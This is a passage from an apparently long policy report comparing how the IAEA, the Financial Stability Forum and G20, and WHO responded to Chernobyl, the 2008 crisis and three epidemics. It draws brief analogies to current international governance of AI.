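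Groups of experts then wrote the guidelines. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered practical questions such as who directs a foreign rescue team and who pays for it. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) dealt with notification, and Soviet experts took part in the drafting meeting. States could copy terms from both documents into their own agreements, but neither was binding.

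In 1985 Eklund's successor, Hans Blix, also set up the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) to advise him on safety principles and current problems. Its 14 experts came from industry, research and national regulators. The group was about a year old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

### From the explosion to two treaties

The explosion early on 26 April 1986 and the fire that followed killed about thirty plant workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive dust over much of Europe. The rest of the world learned of the accident two days later. Blix flew to Moscow in early May, and on 9 May the Soviet government told him it was willing to give the agency information. On 21 May the Board called a meeting of experts to review the accident and convened a group to draft the two conventions that earlier Boards had refused Eklund.

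Experts from 62 states started drafting two conventions in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts on 15 August. Soviet scientists and engineers came to Vienna from 25 to 29 August to present their account of the accident and answer questions from foreign colleagues. INSAG wrote its report the following week, with help from several Soviet experts. On 26 September the General Conference, meeting in special session, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency.

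Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments. The drafters had also made the notification convention easy to bring into force. Only three states had to consent, and a state could do so just by signing. The convention took effect on 27 October, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

### A text left over from the last accident

Much of the wording already existed. Under the 1985 guidelines, states should report a release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The same phrase sets the threshold in the notification convention, reproduced in full in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The guidelines also list what a government should tell its neighbours, including which facility is involved, what it is releasing, the weather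 and the protective measures taken. The drafters kept the whole list and added a few items, such as the cause of the accident. They also borrowed from the assistance guidelines, including the rule that the country asking for help has overall control of the operation while the visiting team keeps its own leader.

That left the negotiators free to spend most of their four weeks on points the guidelines had not settled. According to the record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the hardest was whether states must also report accidents with nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted the duty to cover every nuclear accident. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any direct or indirect mention of weapons. The chairman resolved the dispute with a separate article under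 which states "may" report other accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China said they would do so voluntarily.

Even well-worded guidelines needed political support to become binding. The American expert recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for binding conventions until the previous few months. Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into conventions had taken considerable political will, and he still found the compromise somewhat disappointing. The events fit Kingdon's account of policy windows well. Three Mile Island led governments to prepare a text that they would not yet accept as law, and after Chernobyl they needed one quickly.

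### Why Moscow cooperated

No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to explain the accident. It could not hide the accident itself, however, because other countries could measure the fallout. Poland had run a monitoring network since 1964, and the agency gathered data from radiation authorities across Europe. Moscow could have concealed the causes by saying nothing, but this would have left foreign governments to guess at them. A failing AI system, by contrast, may leave no evidence outside the computers of its developer and its victims.

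Mikhail Gorbachev had also begun to promote *glasnost*, or greater openness, in the Soviet Union, and Fischer describes the August meeting as a breakthrough for it. According to the IAEA's record, Hungary's delegate at the special session thanked the Soviet government for its specialists' open and detailed presentations.

The choice of forum probably helped too, because Soviet officials could admit serious failures at the IAEA without discrediting the whole nuclear industry. The Soviet Union had influence in the agency. In 1981 it and its allies had blocked two candidates for director general before everyone settled on Blix. The agency also existed partly to promote nuclear power, which Moscow wanted to keep building. In a statement that the IAEA circulated to its members, the Soviet side defended the industry's safety record over thirty years. Many of the foreign experts in Vienna came from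 countries that relied on nuclear power and needed to regain public trust in it. Italy's expert said it would be inadvisable to go on developing nuclear power without public support.

The conventions also required little of the Soviet Union. They applied to future accidents, excluded weapons and gave nobody the right to inspect a Soviet plant.

### What the duty to notify leaves out

Under the convention, a state must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another country. The convention does not define how serious that effect must be, so the government of the state where the accident happened judges this first. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on this point, arguing that a government should have to give warning until it was clear that the accident would not affect other states.

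On a strict reading, the convention would not have covered Three Mile Island, because no significant radiation escaped from the plant. It does not cover near misses either, although they can teach other operators a great deal. A law journal note, *Chernobyl*, recommended amending the convention to require states to report lesser incidents too.

The conventions gave states new duties towards one another, but they gave the agency hardly any power over those states. Its new tasks are to pass on notifications, answer requests for the information it has received and keep a list of contact points. It cannot investigate whether a government has told the truth. Governments may supply details in confidence, and any state can exempt itself from arbitration and from the International Court of Justice when it joins. The American and Brazilian experts were pleased that the conventions would not in themselves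 cost anything extra.

Some governments had wanted more. A draft resolution before the special session, published by the IAEA (1986), asked states to examine binding safety standards for nuclear plants and described verification of them by agency staff as desirable. The General Conference agreed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities and that the agency should encourage cooperation.

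Binding rules on safety itself took much longer. The secretariat had been seeking a convention since the late 1960s, but serious work began only in 1992, after an initiative by the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer. Governments completed the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident. Its drafters left out any reference to the agency's detailed safety codes because they feared writing into law standards that would soon change. The convention's preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Member states report on their own safety measures and review one another's reports at regular meetings, but the convention provides for no inspectors or penalties.

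### INSAG's two accounts of the accident

INSAG's first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), was quick and well informed but wrong on an important point. It draws mainly on what Soviet experts wrote and said in August. They explained that the operators had been testing whether a turbine could briefly supply emergency power as it slowed down. During the test the operators ran the reactor at a dangerously low power level, switched off important safety systems and withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Power then rose to about a hundred times its normal maximum within four seconds.

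The members of INSAG mentioned that the reactor's design made it unstable at low power, but they stressed the operators' violations of the rules. They thought the rods had failed to stop the reaction because the rods were too far out of the core. They also warned that their conclusions were provisional and that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

In 1992 INSAG published a revised account that put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. The control rods were faulty and, in Fischer's summary of the new findings, dropping them into the core to shut down the reactor probably contributed decisively to the explosion. Soviet specialists had discovered the fault in 1983 at a plant of the same type in Lithuania, but the authorities had done little or nothing about the design's known defects. INSAG still stood by the general conclusions of its first report, according to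 the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). But the first report had not adequately explained why the operators' last attempt to save the reactor failed.

Fischer writes that nobody at the August meeting sensed that the Soviet participants were withholding or distorting information. However, their foreign colleagues had little means of checking. Outsiders could measure the fallout themselves, but they depended on the Soviet Union, which had built and run the reactor, for information about the causes of the accident.

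The panel was in a similar position when it assessed the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in 2026. Neither group could demand records, and both relied heavily on the party responsible. INSAG questioned Soviet experts in person for five days and consulted some of them while it wrote. The panel had only published reports, but these included METR's and Hugging Face's, while INSAG had no comparable outside investigation of the plant. The parts of the panel's account most likely to need revision are therefore those based mainly on OpenAI's own statements, such as what happened inside the company in May and June.

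INSAG also made recommendations, which the secretariat used in planning a larger safety programme, whereas the panel is not allowed to prescribe anything. INSAG still existed six years later, when it corrected itself, but the panel might not last that long.

### Would it have happened without the agency?

The first two of the five questions have clear answers. Before the accident, the IAEA already had nearly every relevant government as a member, a safety programme and a usable text. Within five months of the accident, it had two treaties to administer. Its safety work also grew. A UK government note from the 1986 General Conference lists an expanded safety programme among the proposals for work after Chernobyl, and the Board approved one in December.

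The Board and the General Conference formally made the decisions, but they depended on a few states. Only the Soviet Union could supply the facts about the reactor. The drafting group worked by consensus, so the nuclear-weapon states could exclude accidents involving their weapons from the duty to notify, and governments that wanted a broader treaty had to accept what those states would sign.

Whether governments would have reached the same result elsewhere is harder to judge. Some European neighbours had been signing notification agreements with one another since 1977, according to Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of industrial democracies, had started its own incident-reporting system after the IAEA's attempts to set up a global one met resistance. Western countries could therefore have made their own arrangements without the IAEA, but they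 would have found it much harder to include the Soviet Union, and probably could not have done so by September. The drafting records show governments arguing about what the treaties should cover, not where to negotiate them. In the terms that Jupille and his colleagues use, the IAEA was the focal institution for nuclear accidents.

Still, the agency had failed to get the same conventions adopted after Three Mile Island. Its existence made a fast response possible in 1986, but governments wanted one only after a disaster crossed borders.

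Most of the changes lasted. By August 1987, 68 states had signed or ratified the notification convention, including Iran, Israel and both superpowers. Brazil made the first request for help under the assistance convention that year. Demand for the agency's expert reviews of power plants rose from six missions in 1986 to eleven in 1989, then settled at five to seven a year. Interest faded, as it usually does after a crisis, but the treaties stayed in force.

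The Dialogue could not have done what the agency did. Blix could travel to Moscow on his own initiative, and his Board could act less than four weeks after the explosion. The Dialogue has no director, board or staff of its own. Its narrow mandate may be a smaller problem. Watanabe points out that the IAEA's statute does not expressly mention drafting conventions either, and governments still used the agency to draft them. But the agency had lawyers and engineers who could prepare a text, and a conference of member states that could adopt it. A similar agreement on AI would have to go through the General Assembly or a separate conference. The 1986 convention also requires the agency to keep a contact point available at all hours to receive news of an accident, while the Dialogue has nobody to receive such news between its yearly meetings.

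## The 2008 financial crisis, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum

The Financial Stability Forum had fewer than ten staff in 2007 and no power over anyone, whereas the IAEA before Chernobyl had a permanent staff, a board and nearly every relevant government as a member. Within seven months of the collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers, governments had turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board. The UN's advisers on AI later named the Board as a possible model for monitoring severe risks. In the same months, the G20, until then a little-noticed meeting of finance ministers, became a summit of heads of government. This case is closest to the claim about latent crisis infrastructure, because both bodies had done little but talk before the crisis.

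### Two products of the Asian crisis

Both bodies were created in 1999 in response to the financial crisis that began in Asian currency markets in 1997 and spread to Russia and Brazil. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors founded the Forum in February 1999 on proposals by Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, according to the Bundesbank's *Financial Stability Board (FSB)*. Tietmeyer had found that separate committees set international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets, and that none could see risks building up across the whole system.

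The Forum brought those committees together twice a year with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, and officials from each G7 country's finance ministry, central bank and financial supervisor. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore soon got one seat each, and Switzerland joined in 2007. China, India and Brazil had no seats. Pagliari (2013) explains in *Governing Financial Stability* that the G7 countries preferred this modest arrangement to a new institution with real power over their domestic rules.

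The G20 of finance ministers and central bank governors, founded in September 1999, did include the large developing economies. It had no formal rules on membership or decisions and no authority to make rules for anyone else. *The G20 Leaders and Global Governance* (Woods, 2010) credits the group with building agreement on how countries should restructure their debts in its early years, but finds that its influence then declined.

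The Forum also started well. In its first year it chose twelve standards for every country to follow, studied hedge funds and short-term capital flows, and graded offshore financial centres on how well they cooperated with foreign regulators. It then published no more reports on particular subjects until the crisis (Helleiner, 2010, *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board*). The IMF and the World Bank checked compliance with the standards only in countries that volunteered, and those governments could block publication of the results. The United States urged emerging economies to undergo these reviews but refused to undergo one itself until 2008.

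The Forum's worst failure came just before the crisis. *Arbiters Amiss* (Blustein 2013) uses confidential records to reconstruct the Forum's meeting of March 2007, when the American mortgage market was already showing signs of serious trouble. Randall Kroszner, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, assured members that the affected loans made up only 7 to 8 per cent of American mortgages and had hardly harmed the rest of the market. The summary of the meeting records no objection. A former member told Blustein that this was typical of the Forum, where people were defensive and excessively polite. Brookings (2008), an American think tank, judged in November of that year that neither the Forum nor the G20 had yet lived up to its promise. In early 2007, there was little reason to choose either body to hold in reserve for a crisis.

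### From Lehman Brothers to London

The Forum recovered before Lehman failed. When losses on American mortgages disrupted markets in the summer of 2007, the Forum set up a working group of central bankers, regulators and heads of the standard-setting committees. In October the G7's finance officials asked the Forum to draw up a plan for regulatory reform. The working group produced 67 recommendations in April 2008, and the Forum set deadlines for other bodies to carry out many of them.

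Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. On 18 October the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and President George W. Bush met at Camp David and announced a special summit. Four days later the White House said it would invite the G20 leaders (Guebert 2008, *Plans for the First G20 Leaders Meeting*). The leaders met in Washington on 15 November and adopted a plan of 47 actions. According to Helleiner, the regulatory part closely followed the Forum's April plan.

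At their next summit, in London on 2 April 2009, they promised the IMF about $500 billion in new resources and re-established the Forum as the Financial Stability Board, 199 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. This was about twenty months after the first market turmoil, however, and the Forum had used the early, milder phase of the crisis to write the plan the leaders later needed. The IAEA, by comparison, already had guidelines from an earlier accident. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident could turn out to have been a similar early phase for AI, but the panel has so far produced a diagnosis and no list of measures, because it may not prescribe any.

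### What governments added

The announcement by the Financial Stability Board (2009) and the later accounts by Pagliari, Helleiner and Blustein show how much of the Forum survived.

| | Forum in 2007 | Board after 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | The G7 and five others | The same, plus the rest of the G20 and Spain |
| Reports to | G7 finance ministers and central bankers | The G20 |
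| Duties of members | None | Apply international standards and undergo reviews |
| Role towards standard-setters | Mostly reported on their work | Reviews their work jointly with them |
| Staff | Fewer than ten | About 20 to 25, most of them on loan |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legally binding on members | No | No |

The Board also received tasks to help prepare for the next crisis. It runs early-warning exercises with the IMF, oversees planning for the failure of large cross-border firms, and supports supervisory colleges, in which the national supervisors of an international bank work together.

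The most important new duty was peer review, in which experts from other member countries and international institutions examine how far a country has carried out its commitments. The reviews began with Mexico in 2010. Members must also undergo an IMF and World Bank assessment that was once voluntary. By January 2010, every member had undergone one or was undergoing one, including those that had refused. The United States had dropped its refusal in 2008, before the Board existed, so the new duty cannot have caused that change.

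The Board still cannot make anyone comply. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and its decisions need consensus in a plenary of more than seventy people. Blustein doubts that its reviews will be much franker than the Forum's discussions, because members know that if they treat others harshly, they will be treated the same way. Woods quotes *The Economist*, which imagined "some pen-pusher in Basel" telling the US Congress in 2015, in the middle of a boom, that banks were taking too much risk.

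Pagliari finds it partly paradoxical that governments responded to the crisis by giving the Forum more to do, since the crisis began in the countries that dominated the Forum and the Forum had done little to prevent it. Its obscurity may have protected it, because abolishing a body few people had heard of would have satisfied nobody. Its work since the summer of 2007 had also given officials reason to trust it.

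### Why Bush chose the G20

Sarkozy had pressed hardest for a summit. His office maintained that he had first proposed one in a speech to the UN General Assembly, according to the G20 Research Group's *G20 Economic Summit*. IPS News reported that he wanted a meeting of the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) but Bush rebuffed him. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, offered to host the summit at UN headquarters in New York. Ban was instead invited to Washington, along with the heads of the IMF, the World Bank and the Forum. In *Remarks at the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy*, Bush (2008) said his first decision was whom to invite.

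The G8 did not include China, which had the world's largest foreign exchange reserves. The rich countries wanted every large economy to stimulate demand and keep its markets open, and they could not achieve much if China, India and Brazil did the opposite. A meeting at the UN, where every country has a vote, would have been too large to manage, according to The Washington Times (2008).

The IMF had the staff and expertise, but Woods argues that formal organisations are hard to use quickly because governments gave them authority on condition that they follow fixed procedures. The IMF also could not tell the World Bank or the World Trade Organization what to do, and it was already weak when the crisis began. Helleiner (2016), in *Legacies of the 2008 Crisis for Global Financial Governance*, notes that the IMF's outstanding loans had shrunk to $10 billion before the crisis and that many Asian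 governments still resented the conditions it had imposed on them in the 1990s. South Korea's finance minister refused to ask it for help even in autumn 2008.

That left the G20. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Washington Times that it was as good a group as any "and it already existed". He said a new one would have been "an enormous diplomatic nightmare". His remark is contemporary evidence that governments try existing institutions first, but he was an outside analyst, so it does not prove what Bush's advisers thought.

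Bush got little more from the G20 than a list of members, however. His proposal apparently surprised even the G20's finance ministers, who were in Washington for their October meeting, according to Africa Portal's *Towards a New ‘Washington Consensus’*. The list was still valuable, since arguments over whom to invite could otherwise have used up the three weeks in which officials prepared the summit. Even with the list, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Venezuela asked to be included, and France offered Spain the seat it held as president of the European Council.

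In return for attending the Washington summit, the emerging economies got a promise that the Forum would admit more of them. Brazil and China won this promise over objections from some Western officials. Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, who had worked with Sarkozy on a common European position, hosted the London summit that carried it out.

### The General Assembly's attempt

Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, a Nicaraguan priest and former foreign minister, presided over the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2008. Asked which of the G7, the G8 and the G20 would do most about the crisis, he answered, "I prefer the G192", meaning all the UN's members at the time. In October 2008 he appointed a commission of experts under Joseph Stiglitz, an American economist and Nobel laureate. According to Wade's *The G192 Report* (2012), he hoped to set a precedent for expert commissions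 that would serve the Assembly on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN scientific panel on AI is close to such a commission.

The Stiglitz commission proposed a council to replace the G20 and a new global reserve system that industrialised countries could not veto, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *U.N. Panel of Leading Economists Calls for Council to Replace G20*. The commission received nothing from the UN's general budget, and most of its money came from member states that have never been publicly named.

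Wade, an economist at the London School of Economics who sympathised with the project, accuses the United States and Britain of obstructing it. He writes that British diplomats telephoned nearly all the commission's members and told them to resign to avoid embarrassment. None resigned. Wade gives no source for the calls, but the United States stated its position publicly. It approved the final document of the UN's June 2009 conference on the crisis, and its delegate then declared that the UN "does not have the expertise or the mandate" to direct reform of the financial system. The American delegate who opposed the AI panel's members in February 2026 made almost the same argument.

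Green (2009) reported for Oxfam, in *Did you notice last week's UN Conference on the crisis*, that fourteen heads of state attended the UN's conference on the financial crisis, ten of them from Latin America. According to the Global Policy Forum, Western governments had removed most of the concrete proposals from the final text. In the United Nations' *Outcome of the Conference on the World Financial and Economic Crisis* (2009), governments acknowledged the $1.1 trillion programme that the G20 had announced in London and resolved to strengthen the UN's role in economic affairs. The General Assembly set up a working group to follow up on the outcome. Three years later, the process had led to a two-day debate that no head of a major organisation outside the UN attended.

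Green found some value in the text, which paid more attention to the poorest countries than the G20 had and kept ideas such as temporary halts to debt payments under discussion. But the countries with the money had already made their decisions in London. The commission's fate shows that universal membership gave the UN little influence over the governments whose cooperation mattered most. D'Escoto Brockmann created the commission after the shock, though, so a standing UN panel with an established reputation might have fared differently.

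### Cause or convenience

Governments cooperated much more in 2008 than in the early 1930s, when they abandoned the gold standard, defaulted on debts and imposed new controls on capital. Helleiner's 2016 article lists several explanations that scholars have given: the United States was committed to cooperation, the leading powers agreed more about what to do, their economies depended on one another more, and they had existing institutions to build on. The experience of the 1930s suggests that existing institutions were not enough by themselves. Governments had founded the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, in 1930, and it did little to stop the breakdown in cooperation.

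American officials also had a domestic reason to want stricter international standards. Voters were demanding tighter rules at home, and, as Helleiner explains, officials feared that American banks would lose business unless other countries tightened theirs too. Without the Forum, they would probably have worked through the separate standard-setting committees or founded something similar. The demand for reform came from outside the Forum, whose own contribution was the April 2008 plan. That plan saved the leaders months of drafting and probably made the result more coherent.

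The largest emergency measure came from the Federal Reserve, not the G20 or the Financial Stability Forum. By late 2008, fourteen central banks had arrangements to borrow dollars directly from the Federal Reserve and were drawing nearly $600 billion. The Federal Reserve decided which countries qualified, and it judged India, Indonesia and South Africa, among others, unworthy of support. Like the AI channel between Washington and Beijing in 2026, these arrangements were quick because few parties had to agree, and countries outside them had no say.

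The upgrade of the Forum was easy to approve because it needed no treaty for parliaments to ratify, and leaders simply announced it in a communiqué. By contrast, the IMF reforms that the G20 endorsed in 2010 to give emerging economies more influence needed approval from the US Congress, which delayed them for years.

The Board has long outlasted the cooperation that produced it. G20 leaders endorsed its charter in September 2009 and agreed in 2011 to give it legal personality and more financial autonomy. Woods considers the London summit the high point of that cooperation, and cites reports that 17 of the 20 members had adopted protectionist measures after promising not to. By the Toronto summit of 2010, the United States and Europe openly disagreed over whether to keep spending or cut deficits. Many of the new rules on derivatives, the contracts that had helped spread the losses, came late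 and differed from country to country.

### A closer relative than the panel

Like the Forum and the G20 of 2007, the panel and the Dialogue have small, borrowed staffs and no binding powers, and many people expect little from them. Banking Day's *FSF now the Financial Stability Board* called the Forum a talking shop even as governments upgraded it. The weakness of the panel and the Dialogue therefore does not by itself rule out a similar upgrade.

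The Financial Stability Forum's members were the officials who would have to carry out its decisions. A supervisor who accepted a recommendation in Basel could start applying it at home, and had legal access to the banks' books. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and cannot order anyone to act, and most governments at the Dialogue do not regulate any leading AI developer. The Forum could also make recommendations, and its 67 proposals were the main reason leaders found it useful.

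The new Board also had a powerful supporter in the US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, who described it as a fourth pillar of economic cooperation alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The panel and the Dialogue have no comparable supporter in Washington.

The two UN bodies have the broad membership that the Forum lacked. The Forum's narrow membership was a weakness in 2008, but the G20 corrected it by adding about a dozen members, far fewer than a universal body would have required.

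The network of national AI safety institutes looks more like the Forum, because its members are government bodies with technical staff and it began without China. To repeat what the G20 did in 2009, leaders could invite China to join, widen the network's mandate and announce the change at a summit. The UN would probably only be invited to attend, as Ban Ki-moon was in Washington.

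## The World Health Organization in three epidemics

The IAEA and the Financial Stability Forum each grew after a single crisis, so it is hard to separate what the institution contributed from what the event did. The World Health Organization (WHO) went through three major epidemics in less than twenty years. After SARS in 2003, governments gave it new powers. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the UN created a separate mission to run the response. After COVID-19, governments negotiated a treaty through WHO, and WHO's largest funder left.

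WHO is the UN's health agency, founded in 1948, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its members meet each May in the World Health Assembly, which can adopt binding rules. The most important are the International Health Regulations, which set out what governments must report about outbreaks and how far they may restrict travel and trade in response.

### SARS and a revision ten years in the making

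In 2003 the Regulations still covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could act only on outbreak news supplied by the affected government, and governments routinely failed to supply it. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, mentions one exception, in 1970, when WHO published information about cholera in Guinea that the government had not reported.

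The World Health Assembly ordered a revision in May 1995, but the target date slipped four times, from 1998 to 2004. WHO's staff first proposed that governments report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, but dropped the idea after a disappointing field trial. They then proposed requiring governments to report any public health risk of urgent international concern, whatever its cause.

Meanwhile, the WHO had begun to work as if the new rules already existed. In 1997 it set up an informal alert network that used information from non-state sources as well as governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 it used the network to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries, although the Regulations gave it no authority to use unofficial reports.

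SARS was a new and often fatal pneumonia. Doctors first recognised it in late February 2003, when staff at a hospital in Hanoi fell ill, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). Within two weeks WHO learned of similar outbreaks in Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto. China, where the disease had begun, was slow to share what it knew. WHO issued global alerts and advised against travel to some affected places. Fidler (2003) explains in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* that neither the Regulations nor WHO's constitution expressly allowed WHO to issue such alerts. Only Canada protested, and it objected to the advisory about Toronto, not to WHO's right to issue one.

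On 28 May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked WHO's Director-General to keep using unofficial reports and to alert the world to serious threats. The resolution was not legally binding, but it showed WHO's staff that governments accepted what they had done. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases, said of the use of unofficial reports, "That way we know that next time we can do what we're doing now."

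WHO's staff had suggested that their teams could study an outbreak on site after only informing the government concerned. Under the adopted text, the teams are instead to collaborate with national authorities, so a government can still keep them out.

After SARS the revision moved much faster. WHO released a full draft in January 2004, and more than 500 delegates from over 150 countries began negotiating it that November. An outbreak of bird flu in Asia added to the pressure, as Fidler (2004) notes in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*. The hardest disputes were over issues largely outside ordinary disease control. The United States wanted the rules to require governments to hand over samples and information if they had evidence of a deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radiological agent, while Brazil and Iran wanted to delete that requirement.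 China resisted attempts to bring Taiwan under the rules. Delegates settled the text on 14 May 2005, and the World Health Assembly adopted it nine days later.

The new Regulations let WHO act on reports from non-state sources, after asking the government concerned to verify them. WHO's Director-General can declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The affected government can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. WHO can then recommend how countries should respond, though it cannot compel them. Governments must report events that might amount to such an emergency and maintain a minimum capacity to detect and contain outbreaks.

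The governments thus wrote into law much of what WHO had already shown it could do. Without SARS they might still have revised the rules, but probably later, given how often the deadline had moved. The same result is harder to imagine without WHO, because no other organisation had the draft, the network or the record of having just helped stop an epidemic.

### Ebola and the mission created beside WHO

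WHO's power to declare an emergency was useful only if its Director-General was willing to use it. An Ebola outbreak began in West Africa in 2013, but Director-General Margaret Chan did not declare an emergency until 8 August 2014. WHO's executive board asked for an outside assessment. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), six experts led by former Oxfam chief executive Barbara Stocking, called the delay significant and unjustifiable.

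Experienced staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had warned that the outbreak was serious. Stocking and her colleagues concluded that the staff's warnings either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them. The leaders were reluctant to challenge governments and worried about the affected countries' economies. They also remembered the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 flu in 2009.

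WHO was short of people and money too. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, its regional office for Africa had fewer than ten staff in its core team for outbreaks and emergencies. Less than a quarter of WHO's budget came from members' compulsory dues, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. WHO had no core fund for emergencies.

Member states had also neglected their obligations under the Regulations. By November 2014 only 64 had told WHO that they had the required capacities, while 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied. During the epidemic nearly a quarter of members breached the rules by imposing travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended. These restrictions harmed countries that had reported their cases openly, which gives governments a reason not to report future outbreaks.

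By mid-September there were nearly 5,000 reported cases and over 2,500 deaths, and cases were doubling about every three weeks. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), Ban Ki-moon wrote that the epidemic was no longer just a public health crisis and announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). Its head would report to him and lead operations on the ground, while WHO kept the lead on health questions. UNMEER was the first emergency health mission the UN had created, according to WHO (2014).

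Two days later the UN General Assembly unanimously welcomed the plan in its resolution *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014). The steps Ban described would cost almost $1 billion over six months, according to the United Nations' *Gravely Concerned over Ebola Outbreak in West Africa, General Assembly Adopts Resolution* (2014). The United States, China, Britain and France spoke in support.

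This bypassed WHO, which already had a mandate to respond to health emergencies, but the move was not hostile. Ban had consulted Chan, and she told the Security Council that they were jointly calling for a UN-wide effort, as Infection Control Today reported. They needed vehicles, supplies, soldiers and the attention of heads of government, and WHO was an organisation of technical experts who mostly wrote guidance. WHO had also lost the confidence it would have needed to take charge, because it had been slow to start.

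The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel credited Ban and UNMEER with raising money and political support but judged the mission less successful in the affected countries. UNMEER took two critical months to set up at the height of the epidemic and often bypassed the UN's existing system for coordinating aid. Its creation also led to the closure of a cheaper regional centre that eleven countries had asked for. The panel's six experts advised the UN never to create such a mission for a health emergency again.

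They also considered a permanent new agency. Based on the history of four others, including UN Women and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, they estimated that it would take one to two years to set up. Starting it would cost at least $100 million, its overheads would be at least as much every year, and it would still depend on WHO for expertise. They recommended strengthening WHO instead, and member states had taken the same view at two meetings that year. This is unusually direct evidence for the second premise, because people compared the existing body with a new one and chose the existing one. But they did so after the worst of the emergency, during which the General Assembly had endorsed a new mission within two days.

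Member states then reformed WHO but committed little new money to it. In May 2015 the World Health Assembly created an emergency fund with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions, and declined to raise dues by the 5 per cent Chan had requested. A year later it approved a single programme for health emergencies, which combined work that WHO had split between departments. Stocking and her colleagues had also wanted a level of alert below a full emergency, so that WHO could raise concern earlier. WHO (2015) promised that a review committee would discuss it.

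In 2011, reviewers of the response to the 2009 flu recommended changes that member governments never fully carried out. Stocking's group thought the Ebola outbreak might have gone very differently if they had. Mild crises can produce good plans, as Three Mile Island did, but someone has to keep pressing for those plans to be carried out after the fear has passed.

### COVID-19 and the limits of the 2005 powers

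On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned from public reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and they asked China for details the next day. The revised Regulations allowed this kind of early detection. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after his advisory committee split over whether to recommend it.

People still dispute what WHO knew in those weeks and what it should have said. Its leaders publicly praised China's openness, while some of its officials complained in private that China was giving them too little data. The US government maintains that Taiwan warned of the outbreak at the end of 2019 and that WHO ignored the warning. WHO answers that Taiwan's message asked for information and did not report that the disease was spreading between people.

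WHO also had no right to insist on access. An international team did not reach Wuhan to study the origin of the virus until January 2021, and China did not give it the raw data on the earliest known patients. The proposal that WHO staff made in 2003 would not have bound governments to let inspectors in, but its fate had already shown how little they wanted ones who could arrive uninvited.

Governments later changed the law twice. In June 2024 they amended the Regulations to add a level of alarm above the existing emergency, called a *pandemic emergency*. The Ebola reviewers had instead asked for a level below the existing emergency. The amendments also promised poorer countries fairer access to medical products and help with financing, but gave WHO no power to enter a country without its consent. They took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

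The second change was the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It covers prevention, research, and the supply of vaccines and medicines, and it expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or other national measures. But governments left the hardest part of the negotiation to an annex, and countries cannot sign the treaty until it is finished.

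The annex would require countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Countries in the global South want guaranteed benefits before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries want access to the samples without terms that might deter companies. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026.

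At the eighth round of talks, in September, member states still disagreed about which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) described a calm atmosphere and delegations that saw no reason to rush in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. But that month one of the agreement's architects warned about the consequences of delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

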